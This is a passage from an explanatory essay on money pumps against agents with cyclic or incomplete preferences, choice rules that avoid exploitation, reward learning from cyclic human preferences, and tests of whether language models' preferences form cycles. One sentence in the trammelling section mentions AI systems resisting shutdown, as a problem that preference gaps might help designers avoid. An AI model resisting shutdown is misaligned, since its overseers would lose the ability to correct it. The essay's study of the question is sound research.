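| Myopic | A− | A− | C | Pays $2 to swap after the draw | In separate choices and in every series |
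| Backward induction | C | A− | A− | Pays $1 at once | In separate choices, and in payments to forestall its own later choices |
| Self-regulating | C | B | B | Pays $1 at once | In separate choices, and in trades or payments to forestall its own later choices |
| Resolute | A | A | A | Keeps the job it draws and pays nothing | Only in separate choices |

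## How can a cyclic agent choose when all the options are available at once?

A money pump offers Mr. S. one swap at a time. Suppose instead that the department head offers him all three contracts at once and tells him to take one. The usual rule permits an option only if the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. Mr. S. prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so the rule permits nothing. McCulloch's circuit has the same problem when all three ends are available, because its activity never settles.

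Mr. S. still has to choose, so he needs either a rule that lets him take a job even though he prefers another available one, or options other than the three jobs. Decision theorists have tried both approaches.

### A weaker test for the menu

The uncovered-choice rule, which Gustafsson uses, takes the tolerant approach. One option beats another if the agent prefers it. The rule excludes an option only if another available option beats it and also beats everything it beats. C beats A but not B, and A beats B, so the rule keeps A. The same reasoning keeps B and C, so Mr. S. may take any of the three jobs. If A− is also available, the rule excludes it, just as self-regulation did in the upfront pump.

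An older rule, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1970, gives a worse answer. It permits any option in the smallest group that nothing outside the group beats. But A beats A−, A− beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no group smaller than all four qualifies. Schwartz's rule therefore lets Mr. S. accept the full professorship minus a dollar when the same job at full pay is also available, and he could lose a dollar without anyone offering him a trade.

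The uncovered-choice rule avoids that, but it doesn't tell Mr. S. which of the three jobs to take. It also makes his choice between two jobs depend on a third. If only A and B are on the desk, he must take A. Adding C makes B permissible, although he still prefers A to B. Any rule that picks a single job from the three has the same problem, because he would reject the chosen job if the job it beats were taken off the desk.

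### Letting a lottery decide

The other approach also lets Mr. S. choose lotteries over the jobs. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras considered this solution in 1965, and Fishburn developed it independently in 1984.

In Fishburn's theory, a number φ(X,Y) measures how strongly the agent prefers X to Y, and φ(Y,X) is the same number with a minus sign. An expected utility maximiser is the special case in which φ(X,Y) is always u(X) − u(Y). The agent compares two lotteries, p and q, by averaging φ over every pair of results they could give:

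φ(p,q) = the sum, over all X and Y, of p(X) × q(Y) × φ(X,Y)

Fishburn called φ a skew-symmetric bilinear utility function. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the change of sign, and "bilinear" to the averaging. A maximal lottery is a lottery p for which φ(p,q) is at least zero for every lottery q, so the agent prefers no other lottery to p.

A maximal lottery always exists if the menu is finite. The proof uses a game in which two players each name an option in secret. If the first player names X and the second names Y, the second pays the first φ(X,Y), and a negative figure means that the money goes the other way. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every finite game of this kind has a value. The first player can guarantee at least that value on average by randomising in the right way, and the second can keep the first from getting more. The two players are in identical positions,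 so neither can have an advantage and the value must be zero, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. The first player therefore has a lottery that guarantees at least zero on average against every option, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

Suppose Mr. S. prefers job A to job B by 1, B to C by 2, and C to A by 3. These numbers describe how he compares gambles. For instance, he is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of C, because 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. His maximal lottery gives A a chance of 1/3, B a chance of 1/2 and C a chance of 1/6. The table compares this lottery with each job.

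| Lottery compared with | When it gives A (1/3) | When it gives B (1/2) | When it gives C (1/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 × −1 = −1/2 | 1/6 × 3 = 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 × −2 = −1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 × −3 = −1 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

In any three-way cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. B gets the largest chance because the preference between C and A is the strongest. The department head could run this lottery with one roll of a die, giving Mr. S. job A on a 1 or 2, B on a 3, 4 or 5, and C on a 6.

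### After the die has landed

Suppose the die gives Mr. S. the full professorship. He still prefers C to A, so he would pay to become an assistant professor. Whatever job the die gives him, he would pay to move to another, and the standard pump can start from there. The lottery lets him choose sensibly from a menu, but it doesn't protect him in a series of trades.

Looking ahead doesn't solve this either. If his three preferences are equally strong, his maximal lottery gives each job a chance of one third, which is the ticket he holds in Gustafsson's lottery pump. He prefers no other lottery over the jobs to this one, yet he still pays a dollar to stop himself from trading away whichever job it gives him. He could keep the dollar by resolving not to trade and sticking to that.

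Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, defend cyclic preferences against the money pump. They argue that the pump works only because it offers the agent a few pure options at a time and leaves out the mixtures. An agent that could choose from all the mixtures would take its favourite and wouldn't be tempted to exchange it. They also cite Fishburn's complaint that the pump applies "transitive thinking", in the form of money, to preferences that aren't transitive.

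Fishburn's complaint is weak, because the pump needs only something the agent would rather not lose. Brandl and Brandt are right about an agent that holds a mixture, but a lottery ticket stops being a mixture once someone draws the result. Their argument works better where the mixture is itself the outcome. In their example, 100 delegates must choose between four budgets. A majority prefers A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The solution is a budget of one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which spends 25 percent on education, 26.7 percent on transport, 30 percent on health and 18.3 percent on the military. This budget requires no draw, so the delegates never end up with A when a majority prefers C. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns, which real budgets usually have.

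Even a lasting mixture gives limited protection. The totals in the table are all zero, so Mr. S. is indifferent between his mixture and each pure job. If he judges each offer by itself, the department head can get him to trade the mixture for C plus one cent. Once he holds a pure job, the department head can win back the cent and more by selling him the usual swaps.

### Whoever sets the order picks the winner

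The department head can also influence Mr. S. without taking money from him. Suppose he suggests that Mr. S. simplify the decision by comparing two jobs, dropping the loser, and comparing the winner with the third. The job Mr. S. ends up with depends on which two he compares first.

| First comparison | Job held back | Result if he judges each comparison by itself | Result if he looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
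| A or B | C | C | B |
| B or C | A | A | C |
| C or A | B | B | A |

If Mr. S. judges each comparison by itself, the job held back until last always wins, because the only job that could beat it has already lost. If he looks ahead, he gets a different job, but the department head still controls which one. In the first row, Mr. S. knows that A would lose to C and that B would beat C. He is therefore choosing between ending up with C and ending up with B, so he keeps B.

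Social choice theorists call this agenda control. Mr. S. pays nothing, so it isn't exploitation in the strict sense, but it may be worth more than a dollar to the department head. The full professorship costs the department $1,000 a year less than the assistant professorship, and the head can get Mr. S. to choose it just by arranging the order. An agent with a strict transitive ranking would end up with the same job in every order. Mr. S. can protect himself by insisting on seeing all the jobs at once and deciding with one draw, if he then sticks to the result.

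In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey modeled majority voting on policies that differ along two or more dimensions, such as taxes and military spending. Each voter prefers policies closer to her own ideal. He proved that unless there happens to be a policy that no other can beat, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Someone who controls the agenda can then lead the voters even to a policy that they all consider worse than the one they started with.

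A simpler example shows how this can happen. Three committee members each have $33 and care only about their own share. The chair proposes three changes in turn:

1. Members 1 and 2 get $40 each, and member 3 gets nothing. Members 1 and 2 vote for it.
2. Member 1 gets nothing, member 2 gets $41 and member 3 gets $1. Members 2 and 3 vote for it.
3. Member 1 gets $1, member 2 gets nothing and member 3 gets $2. Members 1 and 3 vote for it.

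Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and all three members end up far poorer. One person who decides by majority among three criteria could likewise give up a good option, in three steps, for one that is worse on every criterion. But if the members know all three proposals in advance and look ahead, they accept the first change and reject the other two.

### Training on preferences that form a circle

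Developers of language models face a similar problem with other people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. But a group's preferences can be cyclic, as in Condorcet's committee, and no set of scores can represent a cycle.

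Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through Condorcet's case, in which two-thirds of people hold each of the three preferences in the cycle. The usual reward model represents a two-thirds preference as a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around any loop must add up to zero.

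Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, a reward model ranks answers by how often each would win against a randomly chosen alternative. All three answers in the cycle win equally often, so they get the same score and the cycle is lost.

It is unclear how often this happens with real answers. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But they assumed that each person draws a ranking at random, independently of the others, from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. People agree much more than this model implies about whether a sum is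 correct. A cycle is also harmless if some other answer beats everything in it.

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains language models without scoring individual answers. A neural network estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to another, and two language models play a game in which each tries to give the answer that people prefer. At equilibrium, a model's answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other model. If we take φ to be the probability of winning minus one half, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over answers. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no two answers tie, the equilibrium puts all its weight on one answer only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. Otherwise it randomises among at least three answers. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far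 from its starting point, so they only approximate this equilibrium.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and adds a cyclic part with the same skew-symmetric form as Fishburn's φ. Mr. S.'s preferences of 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way. Suppose B and C have equal scores, A's score is one point lower, and a pure cycle adds 2 to each preference. He then prefers A to B by −1 + 2 = 1, B to C by 0 + 2 = 2, and C to A by 1 + 2 = 3.

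These methods have produced measurable gains. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) estimates that people preferred the Nash-trained model to the reward-trained one 59.8 percent of the time on a summarisation task. Huang and colleagues tested their hybrid on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model can recognise good answers, and then used it to train language models. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization and compared it with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and implicitly assumes a score.

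| Source | Test | With scores only | With the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2, small reward model (Gemma 2B) | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2, larger reward model (Llama 8B) | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Arena-Hard, win rate after training with the small reward model | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| Tsai and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | 37.0% | 45.3% |

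None of these results shows that the gains come from representing human cycles. Huang and colleagues' hybrid learned cycles faster than a purely cyclic model did, but they had constructed those cycles from ratings of different qualities. They also found that the cyclic part of their trained model may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking. Their Arena-Hard result depends partly on a new training schedule, which starts with the scores and gradually adds the cyclic part.

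Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how their method handles intransitive preferences. GPT-4o supplied model answers, rated the candidates and judged the final contest, so part of the gain may reflect its bias toward answers that resemble its own. In a separate set of runs, the full method reached 43.9 percent, but without GPT-4o's model answers it reached 37.0 percent, the same as direct preference optimization.

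## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

An agent with cyclic preferences can face a menu on which every option loses to another. An agent with preferential gaps also has no single scale of value, but it doesn't have this problem. Suppose it has a gap between an apple (A) and an orange (B), and also between the orange and an apple with a one-dollar charge (A−). If someone offers it all three, it can take A or B, because it prefers nothing on the menu to either. As long as its strict preferences contain no cycle, every finite menu includes at least one option that doesn't lose to any other.

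Incomplete preferences are also harder to exploit than cyclic ones. A trader can try to profit when the agent has no preference between two options, but the agent can protect itself without turning down anything it prefers.

### A loss the agent can take or leave

The simplest attempt is what Gustafsson calls the single-souring pump. The agent starts with the apple and knows that it will get up to two offers:

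1. Swap the apple for the orange.
2. Swap the orange for the apple with a one-dollar charge.

The agent doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, so it may accept the orange. It doesn't prefer the orange to A− either, so it may then accept A−. If it makes both swaps, it has paid a dollar for the apple it started with.

The agent doesn't have to do so. Mr. S.'s preferences settled every choice in the upfront pump, but this agent can refuse either offer without acting against a preference. The exploiter can't count on getting the dollar, and may only end up exchanging an orange for an apple. If the agent tosses a coin at each offer, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time. But an exploiter who repeats each offer until the agent accepts would still collect a dollar for every four offers on average, so the agent needs a better way to choose when its preferences don't settle the matter.

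The agent could refuse every swap unless it prefers what it would get. It would then keep its apple. But if the trader were willing to give an apple plus a dollar for the orange, the agent would miss a free dollar by refusing the orange.

Gustafsson recommends precaution instead. The agent should keep the apple, because taking the orange might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A. His argument has four steps:

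- It is irrational to give up A and then choose A−.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Choosing A− over the orange is not irrational, because the apple is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer the orange to A−. This step relies on decision-tree separability.
- The mistake must therefore be giving up the apple. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so it is a mistake even if the agent would have stopped at the orange.

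### Paying one dollar for fear of paying two

Precaution defeats the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson uses precaution to build another pump that forces a loss. The agent again starts with the apple and receives up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series, and if the agent refuses all four, it keeps the apple for free. None of the charges is large enough to give the agent a preference between the apple and the orange.

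| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing could lead to | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep the apple | A− | A−− or B | Accepts |
| Second: pay $2 to keep the apple | A−− | B | Either |
| Third: swap the apple for the orange | B | A or B− | Accepts |
| Fourth: swap the apple for the orange with a $1 charge | B− | A | Either |

As before, the agent reasons from the last offer to the first. At the fourth offer it has a gap, so it might do either. At the third, refusing risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it takes B. At the second, it has a gap between A−− and B, so it might choose to pay two dollars and end up with A−−. To avoid that risk, it pays one dollar at the first offer to keep its apple, even though nobody would have taken the apple or forced it to pay two dollars.

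This pump requires most of the premises of the pumps against cycles, and the premises behind precaution. It also requires gaps to be symmetrical: if a slightly worse apple leaves the choice unsettled, a slightly worse orange does too. The premises about precaution are the most doubtful. They apply even to an agent that is certain it would stop at the orange, perhaps because it always settles gaps in favour of oranges. Gustafsson accepts this consequence, and says that certainty would help only if it were irrational for the agent to break its habit. Separability implies that it would not be irrational.

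Gustafsson argues that a finite agent can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options. The agent needs only a method that would rank any two options if it compared them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

### A rule that looks back

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that blocks these pumps. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has swapped its apple for the orange will refuse A−, because it likes A− less than the apple it turned down. It ends up with the orange and keeps its dollar.

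The rule also works in Gustafsson's four-offer pump. Once the agent has refused to pay one dollar, it can't pay two, and once it has refused the orange, it can't accept it with a charge. So if the agent refuses to pay at the start, it can end up only with A or B. It prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B, so it has no reason to pay.

In another of Gustafsson's pumps, the agent must pick one of two pairs, "A− or B" and "B− or A", and then choose from that pair. Precaution doesn't help, because either pair might leave the agent with a worse version of something it could have had from the other pair. Under Thornley's rule, the agent takes B if it picked the first pair and A if it picked the second.

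Resolute choice required Mr. S. to refuse a job he preferred. Thornley's rule never requires an agent to refuse an option it prefers if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the rule now makes it take Z instead of Y. The rule must exclude Y because Y is worse than X. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would be worse than X too. Turning down X could then only have led to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

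Gustafsson rejects this solution because he regards the apple as a sunk cost once it is gone. But his objection doesn't show that the agent should take A−, since he agrees that taking the orange at that point is rational, given the agent's preferential gap between the two. The agent has to settle the choice somehow, and consulting its memory is easier than tossing a coin.

Thornley's conclusion also concerns whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that rational agents need not be expected utility maximisers. They note that many decision theorists already reject completeness as a requirement of rationality.

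Bales, by contrast, accepts that exploitability arguments can support completeness, transitivity and independence. He objects to the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because nobody has found such an argument for continuity. Gustafsson's money pump is enough for Bales's purpose if it shows that agents with incomplete preferences can lose money. But such an agent won't necessarily complete its preferences to avoid the loss, since it could adopt Thornley's rule instead.

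### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) developed this defence into a set of theorems. They cover a stricter standard than avoiding forced losses, under which the agent should never take a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences don't force it to. The agent that refused to swap its apple failed this standard when it missed a free dollar.

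Petersen's theorems require only that preferences meet a condition weaker than transitivity, proposed by the economist Kotaro Suzumura in 1976. The condition rules out any cycle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. An agent can fill all the gaps in its preferences to get a complete, transitive ranking if and only if its preferences meet this condition.

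Petersen's choice rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule removes every option that the agent considers worse than another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as a removed one. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, is indifferent between the pear and a plum, and has a preferential gap between the apple and the plum. The usual rule permits the apple or the plum, because the agent considers neither worse than another option. Bradley's rule removes the pear and then the plum, leaving only the apple.

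Petersen adds a rule for when several plans pass Bradley's test: the agent remembers how they compared earlier and drops any that was then a worse choice than another of them. At the second offer of the single-souring pump, both B and A− pass. But at the start, the agent had an option it preferred to A−, namely A, and none it preferred to B. A− was therefore the worse choice, so the agent takes B.

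Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows in advance what offers it will get always ends up with something that passed Bradley's test at the start. This holds whether the agent picks a plan and reconsiders it at each step or uses backward induction. Backward induction with Bradley's rule alone doesn't guarantee this outcome.

The result extends to series that include chance events. If the agent picks a plan and reconsiders it, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent uses backward induction, this restriction is unnecessary. The proofs assume a finite number of possible plans and preferences that stay the same. Where chance is involved, they also assume that the agent values a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes. The theorems show that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and avoid sure losses, but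 not that training would produce such an agent.

### Do the gaps close over time?

A rule that depends on past choices might gradually remove the preference gaps it was supposed to protect. Before the agent gave up its apple, it might have taken either the orange or A−. Now it always refuses A−, and someone who saw only its recent choices would think it preferred the orange to A−. Each option it turns down can restrict its later choices further, so after a long history it might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. It matters partly because some researchers hope to use preference gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

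Petersen argues that an agent that knows its offers in advance keeps all its preference gaps. At the start of the single-souring pump, the agent could end up with A or B but never with A−, so refusing A− later adds no restriction. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

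Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. If they only give the agent new routes to options it already knew about, it can still choose either way wherever it could before. If they add new options, some of its preferential gaps can close. For example, an agent that swapped its apple for an orange, expecting no more offers, will reliably refuse A− if it is then offered.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect for series without chance events. Suppose the options fall into five groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least five options, the best in each group.

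This limit covers fewer cases than it seems to. The agent surely prefers the orange to an apple that costs $100, and it can compare that apple with a free one, but it can't compare the orange with the free apple. These options don't fall into separate groups, so the theorem doesn't apply. It covers only gaps in the agent's preferences that no charge, however large, would settle.

For ordinary gaps, how well Thornley's rule works depends a lot on how long the agent remembers the offers it turned down. If an agent once turned down an apple plus five dollars in favour of an orange, and applied the rule to its whole life, it would never again choose a plain apple over an orange. If it had also once turned down an orange plus five dollars, the rule would forbid both fruits. A designer would have to decide which past offers still count, because a trader can exploit an agent with too short a memory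 by waiting until it forgets, while an agent with too long a memory ends up choosing as if it had no gaps.

In the discussion below Petersen's article, the AI researcher John Wentworth also objected to the argument about known offers. He thinks safety depends on what the agent actually does, not on what it might have picked at the start. If it chooses a plan on day one and then always acts as if its preferences were complete, all the gaps in its preferences have closed at once.

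The gaps still affect what the agent would do with other options. Let A+ and B+ be the apple and the orange with a dollar added. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may pick A+ or B. Offered A+, B and B+, it may pick A+, because it has a gap between A+ and B+. An observer who concluded from the first choice that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B would wrongly predict that it always picks B+ in the second. But Wentworth is right that nobody could detect the gap by watching one long series of choices that the agent had planned from the start. The same was true of a resolute agent with cyclic preferences.

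### A bargain over pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe another way for gaps to close. Wentworth had earlier argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not do anything wasteful, and this article retracts that claim. It treats such a system as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In the example, John and David share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

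| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get three offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

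They can do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on pepperoni with some probability. They make a random draw when they sign to decide whether David gives up his veto. They choose the probability so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If John always gives up his veto and David does so 61 percent of the time, the results are:

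| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Anchovy | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Pepperoni | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else, so John and David both gain. Together they now act like a single expected utility maximiser that counts David's utilities twice and John's once. With those weights, mushroom is worth 4, anchovy and pepperoni 7 each, and sausage 12. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

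Thornley replied that the vetoes, not the gaps, cause the loss. If an agent with the same preferences knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first swap without a contract, though it may stop at anchovy. A myopic agent might keep mushroom, but it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. John and David are myopic when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could do the planning instead. Gaps could plausibly disappear that way, but this doesn't show that the agent itself would choose to remove them.

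Thornley also showed that filling a gap doesn't always help a myopic agent. Suppose that half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. An agent that can't tell which case it is in will miss the better option half the time, whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin. The contract helps only when some trades are more likely than others. Wentworth and Lorell note that it may also fail if the two sides disagree about which offers are coming.

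Thornley's reply is less complete for an agent that looks ahead but doesn't know which offers it will get. Such an agent can compare whole policies, and it will reject the vetoes because both sides do better with the contract. If it can randomise, any policy that it can't improve for both sides at once maximises some weighted average of their utilities, so within a single planned series of offers it acts like an expected utility maximiser. Its preferences don't determine the weights, though, so it could also have chosen a policy that favoured John.

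### What the rule can do for a cycle

The money pumps against Mr. S. support only acyclicity, and Gustafsson needs completeness to derive transitivity from it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. These preferences are acyclic but not transitive. A trader might let the agent choose between A and C, hope that it takes C, and then sell it B for one cent and A for another. The possible results are A, C, B minus one cent and A minus two cents. The agent prefers B minus one cent to C, and it prefers A to both B minus one cent and A minus two cents. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that knows the offers therefore takes A immediately and pays nothing.

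Thornley's rule would also save Mr. S. his dollar in the upfront pump. He refuses to pay, and then refuses the associate professorship (B). When the department head offers him the assistant professorship (C), the rule forbids him to accept, because he has just turned down B and he prefers B to C. So he keeps the full professorship (A) for free. But he prefers C to A, so he must act against his preference, as a resolute agent does. Thornley's proof that the rule never requires this relied on transitivity.

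With more offers, the rule can leave Mr. S. with no permissible choice. He likes each job less than one of the others, so once he has turned down all three, the rule forbids all three. If he refused only soured versions of jobs he has turned down, he would still protect his dollar without ruling out every job. Bradley's rule eliminates all three contracts as soon as Mr. S. sees them together, because he prefers another contract to each one. Bradley proved that the rule leaves at least one option on every menu if and only if the agent's preferences meet Suzumura's condition. Incomplete preferences can meet this condition, but cyclic preferences never do.

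## Do today's language models have cyclic preferences, and can they be exploited through them?

An agent with cyclic preferences needs a defence against money pumps, such as a plan it will stick to or a record of what it has turned down. Language models already negotiate for people and advise households on investments. If their preferences are cyclic, someone could profit at the expense of the people they act for.

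To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a random utility model with the tokens as its options. If a researcher tells the model to answer only "A" or "B", the scores of those two tokens behave like the utilities of the two options.

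A model therefore can't have cyclic preferences within a single prompt. If it sees three options at once, it gives each one a score, and scores can't form a cycle. But when it compares the options two at a time, each pair is a different prompt, and the model may score A differently next to B than next to C. So researchers look for cycles by asking about each pair separately, usually in a fresh session so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

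### A single ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models to choose between two events at a time, presenting each pair in both orders and several times. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, favouring pairs whose events seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

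They then fitted a model in which each event has an average utility μ and a spread σ. For each choice, the model draws a utility for both events and takes the higher one, so that:

P(X,Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²))

Here Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the chance of a model having cyclic preferences among three randomly sampled events fell steeply as models became more capable, to less than 1 percent in the largest ones. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, or put the question after a long software task.

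The larger models were more decisive, which may explain part of the fall in cycles. A model that is close to 50-50 on every pair will produce a cycle in about a quarter of sampled triples even if it has no cyclic preferences. Those cycles disappear if the model comes to follow any single ranking more firmly.

A rate below 1 percent could also mean many cycles. The 500 events form 20.7 million triples, and 1 percent of those is more than 200,000. An exploiter needs only one stable cycle, and the average rate doesn't show whether any of the remaining cycles are stable or all are noise.

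*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The four kinds of outcome were policies and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9 percent for each combination of model and kind of outcome. The models also passed the paper's transitivity checks. A single ranking can correctly predict up to two of the three choices in a three-way cycle, so these figures are compatible with some cycles, but not with cycles everywhere.

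Tests with money give similar results. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios that differed in average return and risk. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, always did. Seven others did at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

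In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 the gambles that Tversky and later psychologists had used on people. They collected 60,000 choices and ran 600 tests, half for weak stochastic transitivity and half for a mixture of rankings. They found only 11 clear violations, all in versions that Meta had trained further for chat or following instructions.

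That record is less impressive than it looks, because a model could have passed both tests without having any preferences among the gambles. Song and colleagues merged the results from the two orders in which they presented each pair, so a model that always took the first gamble listed would have picked each gamble in a pair half the time and passed. Some of the versions without the extra training may have passed this way.

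### One noisy ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them. They used four tasks with 50 items each:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
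- Which of two people should a runaway car hit? (These dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.)
- Which of two US cities has more people?
- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each model compared every pair of items under four wordings, in both orders, with random letters as labels.

If a model ranks items on one scale and its noise is the same for every item, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that, for any three items, it chooses the best over the worst at least as often as it chooses the best over the middle one or the middle one over the worst. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this standard across triples. Chance alone would produce some shortfall, so they estimated how much by giving each item a score equal to its average win rate, fitting a curve that converts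 differences in score into choice rates, and simulating 1,000 sets of answers from it. The models' actual shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. It was still too large when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

Some of the failures were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

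Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the results, because their benchmark assumes that every item is equally noisy. In the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the spread can differ from item to item. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 4 for X and 0.5 for Y and Z. An agent with this single ranking picks X over Y 60 percent of the time and Y over Z 92 percent, but X over Z only 69 percent, so it fails the strong test. Unequal noise could therefore explain many of the milder failures, though it can't explain a majority cycle like the one with the athlete.

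Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a model holds several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. To test this, they fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, allowing for some answers to be random. The table gives the effective number of rankings in each case. Two rankings count as 2 if the model uses them equally often, and as about 1.4 if it uses one 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent.

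| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
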